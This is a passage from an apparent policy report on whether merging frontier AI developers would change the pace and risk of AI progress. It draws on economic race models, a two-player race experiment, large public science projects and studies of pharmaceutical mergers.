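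Researchers' impressions vary widely. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. That implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute alone. But Forethought reports that researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* expected to be only 40% slower with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of about 0.2.

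It should be possible to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Doubling both is like merging two equal developers, and an answer of "1.4 times as much" to that question would put λ at about 0.5. Trammell proposes an experiment in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and see at what point the extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

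### Compute per researcher

A merger combines people as well as chips. If four developers each have 1,000 researchers and 400,000 research chips, the joint project has 4,000 researchers and 1.6 million chips, which is still 400 chips per researcher. If a government instead gave one developer everyone else's chips but not their staff, that developer would have 1,600 chips per researcher.

This matters because economists disagree about how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this as the elasticity of substitution, σ, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, a shortage of chips matters less because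 researchers can make up for it, for instance by designing better experiments. If σ is zero, research needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions.

Their basic model gave 2.58, which would make the two easy to substitute for each other. They then counted how many experiments at nearly the size of a frontier model the compute could run, since larger models may need larger experiments. This gave −0.10, effectively zero. Calculating compute prices differently lowered the basic model's figure to 0.89.

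The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figure of 90% for experiments. They acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the proportion changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

Substitution between compute and researchers matters little when similar developers merge. In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, quadrupling both inputs quadruples research effort whatever σ is, so only λ determines the change in pace. Substitution matters more if the developers have different mixes. Suppose that research needs one unit of compute per researcher, and that one developer has 2,000 units and 1,000 researchers while another has 1,000 units and 2,000 researchers. Each can keep only 1,000 researchers at work on its own,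 for a total of 2,000, but by pooling their resources they can keep all 3,000 at work.

Under the frontier-experiment model, a joint project that used four times the compute to train a model four times as large would also need four times the compute for each near-frontier experiment. It could run no more of these experiments than a single developer did, and with σ at zero its extra researchers would add nothing. Its algorithms would therefore improve no faster than before. To speed up its research, it would have to keep its models at their old size, which Kaplan's data suggest it could do without leaving the frontier.

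### When AI systems do much of the research

Once AI can do research, a developer can use its chips to run AI researchers as well as experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI's July 2026 figures, the share of the company's research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. A joint project could therefore choose its balance between researchers and experiments by moving chips from one to the other.

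The need for human work could still hold the joint project back for a while. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the compute that runs AI researchers and the human staff at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At any value in that range, the tasks that only people can do increasingly limit the rest of the work. The joint project would have every developer's staff to do those tasks.

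As AI researchers become plentiful, compute for experiments may become the main limit on progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* plots a case in which, with a fixed amount of compute, progress could never exceed about 32 times today's pace, however many AI researchers there were. A merger would raise that ceiling by providing more compute for experiments.

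The project could also put the best AI in charge of everyone's experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' "experimental taste", meaning their judgement about experiments, and argues that better taste produces more progress from the same compute. When the paper ran the AI Futures Model with its own estimate of how fast taste improves, the share of simulations in which better taste alone kept accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%.

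It's unclear whether AI researchers' work would overlap more or less than people's. Trammell points out that copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, which makes them easier to coordinate. But they have much the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Any given set of tools also limits how many researchers anyone can usefully coordinate. If a single developer had already reached that limit, adding another developer's AI researchers would achieve little until the tools improved.

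A merger could have a much larger effect if AI research became self-sustaining, so that progress kept accelerating without more chips or people. The head start would no longer level off as ideas got harder to find. With λ at 0.5 and fixed resources, a project four times the size of an isolated developer would do the same research in half the time, so a twelve-month takeoff would shrink to six months unless the project paused. Imitation would offset less of this effect, because a rival's six-month-old secret would represent far more progress than it does now.

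We don't know whether AI progress will become self-sustaining. It did in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, although he warns against treating that as a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, would have to make research 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since early 2025, and they think it is rising.

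### Fewer independent bets

It also matters who decides what to try, because separate developers can back different ideas, and the frontier advances if any of them is right. The analysis so far has left this out by treating research effort as a single quantity.

Suppose the next major advance requires a developer to commit to one approach for a year, and each approach has a 30% chance of working. If four developers try four unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. A joint project that puts everything into one approach does better only if it raises that approach's chance above 76%. If the extra chips and staff raise it only to 50%, the merger makes an advance that year less likely.

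The larger attempt is more likely to succeed when the smaller ones are too small to work. If an approach needs the resources of three developers, for example, four separate attempts will all fail, while the joint project still has its 30% chance.

Separate attempts are also less valuable if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose the assumption has a 50% chance of being right and, if it is, each approach has a 60% chance of working. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the four succeeds falls from 76% to 49%. A joint project with a 50% chance would then do slightly better. So if developers copy each other closely, a merger gains little from sharing their methods and loses little by ending their independence.

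A joint project could try to keep the 76% by giving four internal teams their own budgets and letting them disagree. Forethought notes that such teams might still race each other. They would also be less independent than companies, since one director could close a team whose idea looked hopeless, whereas a separate company only has to persuade its own investors. The same problem arises when AI models do the research. Putting the best model in charge of every experiment would make full use of its judgement, but its blind spots would affect all the research, so the project might do better to use several developers' models.

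## Whether a project without rivals would still hurry

Pooling resources would let a project move faster, but supporters argue that it would also remove much of the reason to hurry. A developer in a race gains by finishing first and bears only part of the harm if its haste causes a catastrophe. A joint project would have no rivals to beat, and it would have to consider all the harm its members would suffer. Economic models support this argument, but the size of the slowdown depends on how much of today's hurry comes from competition, which nobody has measured.

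### The original race model

The argument goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), which models several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and chooses the level of precaution that suits it best, given what the others choose. In this model, adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

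The danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other. Developers negotiating a merger would probably have to show each other how far they had got, and if the talks failed, they would return to a more dangerous race than before.

### The same resources in fewer hands

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to end in doom.

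If the industry's total resources are fixed, splitting them among more firms leads each firm to devote a larger fraction to speed. This raises both the industry's total speed and the probability of doom once someone reaches AGI. In an invented example, four firms with 100 chips apiece might each use 80 for speed, or 320 in total, while one firm with all 400 might use only 160.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size. Reaching AGI has positive expected value for the firms if there are fewer of them than this and negative expected value if there are more, but they race even when it is negative. Dziuda explained in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology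 while spending billions on it.

The result about dividing a fixed pool favours pooling, because it also implies that merging firms without adding resources lowers their total speed. But in the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, however many firms there are, which supports the objection.

These results are compatible because the first is about dividing existing resources among fewer firms and the second is about adding new ones. MacAskill's proposed project would do both, but the model supports only the first part. Shared methods would also make each chip the project devoted to speed more productive.

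More money could still make the outcome safer, because extra resources raise the probability of doom only above a critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because developers can afford more of it alongside their work on capabilities. A rich, lone project might therefore reach AGI earlier and with less risk, in which case the objection would be right about timing but wrong about harm.

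### How much delay a racing lab will accept

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of the slowdown. In the model, each lab chooses one share of its compute to devote to research throughout the takeoff period, keeps 5% for safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Its compute doubles every six months. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger from every later model, so a slower lab has more of it when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain.

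Danger adds up as cumulative hazard, *H*, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). An *H* of 1.39 gives 75%. The important quantity is the value of a month, *V*, the amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. If *V* is 1%, another month lowers *H* by 0.01.

A lab keeps slowing down as long as another month's delay reduces the hazard by enough to justify the wait. The smallest reduction it will accept for that month is its hurdle, which depends on what the lab gains by arriving a month sooner.

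1. It receives its payoff earlier, which is worth *r*, the monthly discount rate.
2. It improves its odds of winning the commercial prize that goes to the market leader. With *N* equal labs this is worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Here κ measures how strongly a month's head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.
3. It adds to the hazard, but its own models account for only one *N*th of the industry's total, so the addition is *V*/*N*.

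The lab stops where the gain equals the added hazard. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, they all arrive together. No lab's odds of winning change, and the labs as a group bear all the hazard. The rule that maximises their joint payoff therefore sets *V* = *r*. The racing formula gives the same result when *N* = 1, so a lone project would behave like labs under a common rule.

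Gan assumes three labs and sets *r* at 0.25% a month (3% a year), κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The racing hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. A racing lab would reject a one-month delay that lowered cumulative hazard by 0.08, while a lone project would accept one that lowered it by only 0.003.

The table gives the outcome for each hurdle. The 37 months in the third row comes from putting that row's research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

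| Who chooses the research share | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three labs with no prize for arriving early | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three racing labs that each count all the hazard from their own research | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
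| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The four labs would go even faster if they could, but 95% is the most they can spend after setting aside 5% for safety.

The prize for speed adds more risk when labs don't count all the danger from their own research. In that case, removing the prize would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. If each lab already counted all the danger, removing the prize would cut the probability from 33% to 6%. A full merger removes both the prize and the failure to count all the danger.

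Gan also considers a less dangerous world, in which the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. The racing hurdle is then only 1.7% a month, because a month of extra safety work removes less hazard. The common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. The slowdown is still large, but it lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the more dangerous world.

The model doesn't directly represent a merger, because each lab's compute stays the same as *N* changes. The two labs in the table therefore have two-thirds of the chips that three would have. This separates the incentive to hurry from the capacity to do so. A merged project would have more chips than a single lab, so it could match that lab's pace with a lower research share.

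Merging some of the labs may achieve much less than merging all of them. The table assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each lab's models instead carry a fixed hazard of their own, Gan's alternative formula gives hurdles of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 8.0% for four. Merging four labs into two would then leave each one almost as eager to race as before. Total risk would still fall, mainly because fewer labs could cause a catastrophe.

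### What the numbers rest on

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chooses κ to produce that share. Half is reasonable, given Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, but nobody has measured how much a month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning the market.

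The fit counts every reason for speed that the model leaves out as an effect of competition. Suppose a head start is worth nothing, but the people who run each lab badly want to see AGI soon and treat every month's delay as a loss of 2.75% of everything at stake. With three labs, the hurdle would be 3 × 2.75%, or 8.25%. The labs would move exactly as fast as in Gan's baseline, and an outsider could not tell the two cases apart.

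A merger would then work less well. The joint project would take all the hazard into account, but its leaders would be just as impatient, so its hurdle would be 2.75%. At that hurdle, the table shows a 37-month takeoff and a 33% risk of catastrophe. In the less dangerous world, the same reasoning gives a risk of about 8%, compared with 3.8% under Gan's common rule. So even if none of today's hurry came from the prize, merging would double the takeoff period and more than halve the risk, though the risk would be 33% rather than 6%.

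The slowdown also depends on safety research being effective. If the labs learned nothing about safety from having more time, delay would only expose the world to dangerous models for longer. Each extra month would do more harm than good, so neither racing labs nor a lone project would slow down.

The project's pace would also depend on how dangerous its leaders believe the full-speed race to be. At a research share of 50%, the value of a month is 8.3% if that race carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, 0.63% if the chance is 10%, and 0.31% if it is 5%. The last figure barely exceeds a lone project's hurdle of 0.25%. The value of a month at that share is proportional to cumulative hazard, so a project whose leaders put the chance below about 4% would have no reason to go slower than today's labs.

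That isn't a remote possibility. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5 to 10% chance of catastrophe, although people who assumed a full-speed takeoff would presumably give a higher figure. A merger can make a developer take full account of the danger it recognizes, but it can't correct an underestimate of that danger.

The 69 months is not a forecast, because it assumes that the labs' compute doubles every six months throughout, which multiplies it by about 2,900. That growth lets the labs in the model finish in under six years with a research share of only 0.06%, which for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have been about 1,000 chips. A merger of the five American developers could keep growing that fast for only about three years before it had all the world's chips. At the same research share, the merged project would therefore take longer than 69 months.

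### An experiment with a two-player race

These models assume that developers make calculated choices. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online, paired them and asked each person to run a company developing a new technology. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

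In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned a player more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

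The winner could still lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as small). Participants' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. However, people in the group with a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe more often than those in the 60% and 90% groups, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32.

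The opponent's behaviour seemed to matter more. In a regression that controlled for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were also about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. This supports the idea that a developer with a comfortable lead hurries less, and a joint project far ahead of everyone else might do the same.

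But the evidence is fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. The effect of being ahead was barely significant (p = 0.048), lost significance when they left out players' first moves, and did not appear among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. In a separate analysis that accounted for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds by only a third, and the result was not quite significant.

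Every game also had a rival, so the experiment didn't test what happens without one. But we can calculate from the payoffs what two players would have done if they had acted as one and wanted the most points. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, they would have earned 118 points together by always playing Safe. Always playing Unsafe would have earned them an average of 54 points when the maximum risk was 60%, but 122 when it was 10%. Merging would have given them a strong reason to slow down in the dangerous game and none in the mild one. As in Gan's model, ending the competition leads to caution only if the danger is large enough to justify it.

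### Motives that survive the merger

Even without competitors, a project's leaders, funders or staff might be in a hurry. In the model, their impatience acts like a higher discount rate, so the earlier table shows roughly how much impatience would undo the slowdown.

A director who wants the credit for AGI might have a 4% chance each month of losing the job through an election or a change of government. If the director cares only about finishing while in charge, each month of delay reduces the expected value of finishing by 4%, on top of the ordinary 0.25%. The resulting hurdle of 4.25% lies between the third and fourth rows, so the catastrophe probability would be between 33% and 53%. That is still well below the 75% of the three-lab race, but much of the benefit is lost. A founder who wants to live to see AGI and has a 6% chance of dying each year would add only half a percentage point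 a month to the hurdle, raising the catastrophe probability from 6% to about 12%.

These are extreme characters. Most directors would also care about a catastrophe that happened after they left, which would make them more patient. The examples suggest that political deadlines endanger a joint project more than ordinary impatience does, and that it matters whether its leaders can expect to stay long enough to benefit from waiting.

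National prestige could also make a project hurry. A government that has promised its voters AGI by a certain year loses prestige if it misses the date, even if no other country is trying to build AGI. Merging with other developers doesn't remove that pressure.

Budgets can also create pressure to hurry. A legislature that pays for an Apollo-sized project will want results for its money, and chips lose value as better ones appear, so their owner has a reason to keep them busy. Serving customers is one way to do that, and in Gan's model the labs under a common rule use almost 95% of their compute for it. A project that dropped its products to concentrate on research would have fewer uses for its chips. Revenue from products could also ease the budget pressure, but customers who pay more for better models would give the project another reason to improve them. Gan leaves customer revenue out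 of the labs' payoffs, so we can't use the model to determine which effect is larger.

Forethought warned that teams inside the project might also race. If the first team to produce a better model gets the next training run, the racing formula applies inside the organisation, because the teams are competing for a prize and each can hope that another team will be blamed for an accident.

A joint project has a better remedy for this than separate companies do, because it can require its teams to share everything internally. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the hazard that its research added. But companies are reluctant to publish their secrets, and foreign rivals could read them too. A project that kept its teams independent to improve its chance of a breakthrough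 would have to give up some of this sharing.

Having rivals can also slow a developer down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, compare competing firms with firms that maximise their joint profit. Competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But a firm may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk itself, which a joint project could not do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that rivals may even pause for each other's sake if the danger is great enough. So some of the caution a merger would bring might have appeared anyway.

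### When one rival remains outside

Most of the detailed proposals would leave at least one serious competitor outside, usually China. The American atomic bomb project of the 1940s likewise had no domestic rival, but its leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that physicists on both sides worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the American project's leaders, decided to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million, a precision that Polborn calls "pure fantasy". Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans still tested their bomb that July. Losing its original rival evidently didn't stop the project, but the United States was still at war with Japan, so the test doesn't prove that the project would have continued without an enemy.

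Polborn models a contest in which each player decides how much to restrain its technology. If any player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Because the most reckless player determines the risk, a more careful player lowers its own chance of winning without making the world safer. In equilibrium, everyone therefore chooses the same level of restraint as the player who most wants to win. If a small technical advantage almost always decides the contest, all players abandon restraint, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

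A single developer would be safer than two competitors, which are the worst case, and each competitor beyond two makes the contest less reckless. With *N* players, the benefit of pushing a little harder is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.14 for six because a small advantage becomes less likely to change who wins. By Polborn's formula, two is the worst number as long as a player would gain less by winning than it would lose in a catastrophe.

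This counts against a purely American merger, which could reduce a contest between five American developers and one Chinese developer to a contest between two, with nearly twice the incentive to take risks. In Gan's baseline, the merger would help, because two labs race less than three or four. The models differ because Gan assumes that when there are more labs, each accounts for a smaller share of the total danger and so worries less about it. In both models, one developer is much safer than two, so the last rival is the most important one to bring in.

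An outside rival also limits how long a joint project can wait. If the labs can delay arrival by at most 12 months, Gan calculates that the best common rule is a research share of 7.7%, which gives a 30-month takeoff and a 47% chance of catastrophe. That is much lower than 75%, but most of the improvement possible with no limit on the delay is lost. If the project waits out of caution and the rival doesn't, the danger from the rival's models also remains. When one of Gan's three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

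A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), equates the length of a permitted delay with a country's lead over its rival. It cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A limit of 12 months is therefore about as long as the leader could stop before losing its lead.

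A project could get far more safety out of those 12 months by using its chips differently. The 47% figure assumes that the project keeps safety research at 5% of its compute throughout. Gan considers a plan that first puts all the compute into safety research and then follows the original development schedule, starting up to a year late. Because the project's compute has quadrupled in that year, it can keep to the schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the chips this frees for more safety research. This plan also finishes within 30 months, but the chance of catastrophe is 8%, provided that safety research is productive enough. Customers would lose all the value of AI services for the first two years, and about 13% of their value over five years.

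## Whether large merged organisations work faster or slower

Even a joint project in a hurry might move slowly, because organisations formed by merger often work badly. Some critics of Forethought's paper on a single Western project think this inefficiency would outweigh the benefit of pooled chips and slow AI down a great deal. The record of company mergers and multinational science projects gives their view some support. A bad merger could cancel the continuing gain from pooling research, and within about two years it could also erase the head start from combining chips. But large projects run by one government have sometimes been very fast, and Google merged its two AI labs in 2023 without losing its place at the frontier.

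### Where the delay would come from

The most obvious disadvantage of merging is slower decisions. The head of a company can cancel a training run on the day it goes wrong, whereas a project owned by several states may need its members to agree before it changes its plan or budget. AI development also involves thousands of smaller choices, such as whom to promote, which data to buy and when to give up on an experiment, and delays would accumulate if each one needed an extra layer of approval.

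Governments that pay for a project usually want jobs and contracts in return. If each country must receive work in proportion to its contribution, the project can't always use the best supplier, and national staff quotas restrict hiring in the same way. Governments may also spend years arguing about where to build it. A merger of American companies would avoid most of these problems, although members of Congress compete for facilities too.

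Some researchers would leave, perhaps because they dislike working for a government or a former competitor. Security clearance requirements would also exclude some of the foreign staff American labs rely on. Those who stayed would have to discover for themselves what they could otherwise have learned from competitors, as DeepSeek learned from OpenAI that reasoning models work. With no competitors, they also might not notice if their methods were poor.

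A merged project would also depend heavily on one set of managers. Suppose four labs have equal resources but differ in how well they are run, and that a lab one standard deviation better than average moves 30% faster. The best of four is typically about one standard deviation above average, so the frontier advances about 30% faster than it would under average managers. A merged project with average managers would lose that advantage, which would cancel nearly all of the one-third gain from pooling research in the earlier four-developer example. It could avoid the loss by putting the best lab's managers in charge, but a government might choose someone else for political reasons.

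### Five large public projects

| Project | Begun | Planned duration | Actual duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | About 2 years | 3 years, to the first test | About $2 billion at the time |
| Apollo | 1961 | Under 9 years | 8 years, to the first landing | Equivalent to $338 billion over 13 years |
| Human Genome Project | 1990 | 15 years | 12½ years | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars ($3 billion planned) |
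| Large Hadron Collider | 1994 | 9 to 10 years | Nearly 14 years, to the first beam | 2.66 billion Swiss francs planned |
| ITER | 2006 | 10 years, to the first plasma | About 28 years, to the start of research (forecast) | Over $22 billion, four times the first estimates |

The first two projects each had one government in charge, an enormous budget and a rival. Apollo was a race from the start. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* recounts that President Kennedy asked in April 1961 whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the moon. NASA could answer quickly because it had already begun studying a lunar landing.

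Neither project shows that a merger speeds up work already under way. Before 1942 nobody had spent much on building an atomic bomb. Britain had a smaller programme, which joined the American one in 1943. But most of the Manhattan Project's speed came from new money and people, and the frontier AI companies already have both.

The moon race is a better comparison because both sides had the same goal. The Soviet Union divided its lunar effort between competing design bureaus, whose leaders fought over money and rocket engines, while NASA ran a single programme. The Soviet moon rocket failed in all four test launches. Internal competition evidently doesn't guarantee speed, although the Soviet programme also started later and had less money.

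The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, took longer to build partly because CERN's member states chose to spend less. In 1993, CERN calculated that starting experiments in 2002 would require 500 million Swiss francs more than its members were expected to contribute. In December 1994, the members approved a cheaper plan to build the machine in two stages on a constant budget, with experiments from 2004 and full energy by 2008. Contributions from other countries later allowed CERN to return to a single stage, due in 2005, but costs rose and the project was delayed again.

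According to CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider*, the first beam went round the LHC's ring on 10 September 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault damaged the magnets, and research at high energy began only in March 2010, at half the design energy. By then no other collider matched the LHC. Congress had cancelled a larger American collider in 1993, although physicists were still using an older machine near Chicago to look for the Higgs boson, the particle the LHC eventually found.

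ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has had almost every problem that critics predict for a joint AI project. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They argued for about two years over whether to build it in France or Japan. They settled on France in 2005 after promising Japan a fifth of the staff posts and a fifth of the contracts, though Japan would pay only about a tenth of the cost. Most members contribute parts instead of cash, so factories on different continents make components that have to fit together to within millimetres. In 2022 engineers found faults in major components that took years to repair.

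ITER's 2024 schedule delays running the reactor at full plasma current by three years, from 2033 to 2036. The 2016 schedule planned a first plasma in 2025, and the 2024 one starts research nine years later, in 2034. That gap overstates the delay, because according to ITER (2024) the cancelled 2025 test would have been a brief, low-energy trial with little scientific value. Physics World reports that the delay will add €5 billion, and that the director-general would not give a total because contributions in kind make it hard to calculate. Gizmodo puts the cost at over $22 billion and mentions the pandemic as one cause of delay.

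Some critics of centralised AI think ITER is part of a larger failure in fusion research. In the 1960s researchers were exploring many fusion designs, but governments went on to concentrate their money on ever larger tokamaks, the doughnut-shaped reactors of which ITER is the biggest. The critics think better designs may have been neglected as a result. Others reply that fusion was too hard without modern magnets and materials, and that governments pooled their money because the machines had become so expensive. If so, the difficulty of fusion caused both the slow progress and the centralisation.

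### What happened when a rival appeared

The Human Genome Project is the most useful of the five cases, because a rival started halfway through. The project began in October 1990 as a 15-year public effort to sequence all human DNA, led by the United States with important British, French, German, Japanese and Chinese contributions. By early 1998 it had finished only a few per cent of the sequence. That May the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the public budget.

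The public project reacted within days. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity, increased its funding for the project, and by the autumn the project had moved its completion date from the original 2005 to 2003. In early 1999 it moved its target for a rough draft up to the spring of 2000. It announced the draft jointly with Celera in June 2000 and finished the sequence in April 2003.

Competition surely contributed to this, but other things changed too. In 1998 Celera's parent company began selling much faster sequencing machines, which both sides bought. The public project had also spent its early years making maps and improving its methods, and had always planned to do most of the sequencing later. Celera used the public project's data, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast it could have gone alone.

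The rivalry also led the public project to concentrate on a draft with many gaps, which it then spent three years filling. An AI project that reacted to a rival in the same way might release a model before it had finished testing it.

Five cases are too few to show which feature matters most. The two fast projects had one government, ample money and a rival, while ITER had many governments, recurring arguments about money and no serious rival. Any of these differences could explain why ITER was slower, as could the difficulty of the work, since nobody had built a fusion reactor that produced useful power. People also remember Manhattan and Apollo because they succeeded. Germany's wartime nuclear programme had a rival too, but it never came close to a bomb.

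### What happens to research when companies merge

*Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023), a review of the research, found that most studies of mergers between competing companies report large falls in innovation. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found an especially large fall among European drug companies. It compared changes in patenting at merging firms with changes at similar firms that had not merged. Within four years, patenting was down by more than 40% at the merged firms and by 25% at their competitors.

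Part of this decline is deliberate. A firm that already sells a drug gains less from inventing a better one, because the new drug takes customers from the old one. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects to see whether some companies bought possible competitors in order to shut them down. They counted a project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug that treated the same kind of disease in the same way. Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in a given year than acquired projects that didn't overlap. The effect was strongest where the buyer had few competitors and a long time left on its patent. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were made to shut down a possible competitor.

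A publicly funded AI project with no products to protect would have less reason than a merged drug company to close research. It would still close overlapping work, but mainly to avoid paying for the same thing twice. When a merged firm does less research because it has no competitor to beat, that is the same slowdown that models of racing predict, so adding the drug companies' whole decline in research to Gan's slowdown would count some of it twice.

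An earlier drug-industry study by Carmine Ornaghi, which Haucap and Stiebale describe, helps separate weaker incentives from poor organisation. After a merger, research spending fell by about 6% but patents fell by more than 25%, so the firms got about 20% fewer patents for each dollar. A loss of that size would cut the four-developer project's advantage over a single developer from a third to about 6% (1.33 × 0.8).

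If the project's pace instead fell by the full 40%, it would move 20% more slowly than the lone developer (1.33 × 0.6). Combining the five American developers' chips would put it nearly five months ahead at the start, if algorithms improve sixfold a year, but it would lose that lead in about two years. Patents are an imperfect guide, though, because a merged firm may make as many discoveries as before but patent fewer of them.

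### Who leaves and who stays

Ornaghi's later and larger study with Cassi, *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital* (2026), tracked individual inventors through more than 500 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. Inventors became 7 to 17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting. They also became 12 to 19 points more likely to move to another firm, where they produced about 30% fewer patents over the next three years than they otherwise would have. Those who stayed produced about 11% fewer.

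The most productive inventors are normally less likely than others to stop patenting, but after an acquisition that difference largely disappeared. Ornaghi and Cassi couldn't see whether the inventors who stopped had retired, become managers or left the industry. Any who became managers might still be helping the firm's research.

Combining these figures gives a rough idea of the total loss. Suppose that, of 100 inventors at an acquired firm, 12 stop patenting and 15 leave because of the merger. The remaining 73 each produce 11% less, so together they do the work of 65. If all the AI labs in a merger lost 35% of their researchers' output, Forethought's simpler formula would make algorithmic progress only about 12% slower, because the labs would still have all their chips.

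If researchers who leave can start a new company and rent chips, a merger intended to end the race could create another competitor. Several of Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI. A ban on frontier training outside the project would prevent this, but researchers who refused to join would then have to stop doing frontier work, which would slow the whole field.

Integration seems to help the inventors who take part in it. Among inventors who stayed, 57% of later patents involved colleagues from the buying firm, and those who collaborated suffered only small and temporary losses. But they were already more productive before the merger, so collaboration may not be why they did better.

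Some mergers seem to increase innovation. Haucap and Stiebale cite a study across many American industries that found gains, especially when the two firms used similar technology. Studies like this often include mergers between firms that weren't competitors, and those mergers may bring new customers or complementary skills without removing a rival.

### How many competitors research needs

The number of hard disk drive manufacturers fell from a dozen to three in about twenty years. Igami and Uetake (2016), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, used this industry to study how the number of firms affects innovation. They modelled firms choosing whether to innovate, merge or leave the market, and estimated the cost of each choice from what the real firms did. In the model, the incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of firms went from one to three, and then mostly levelled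 off.

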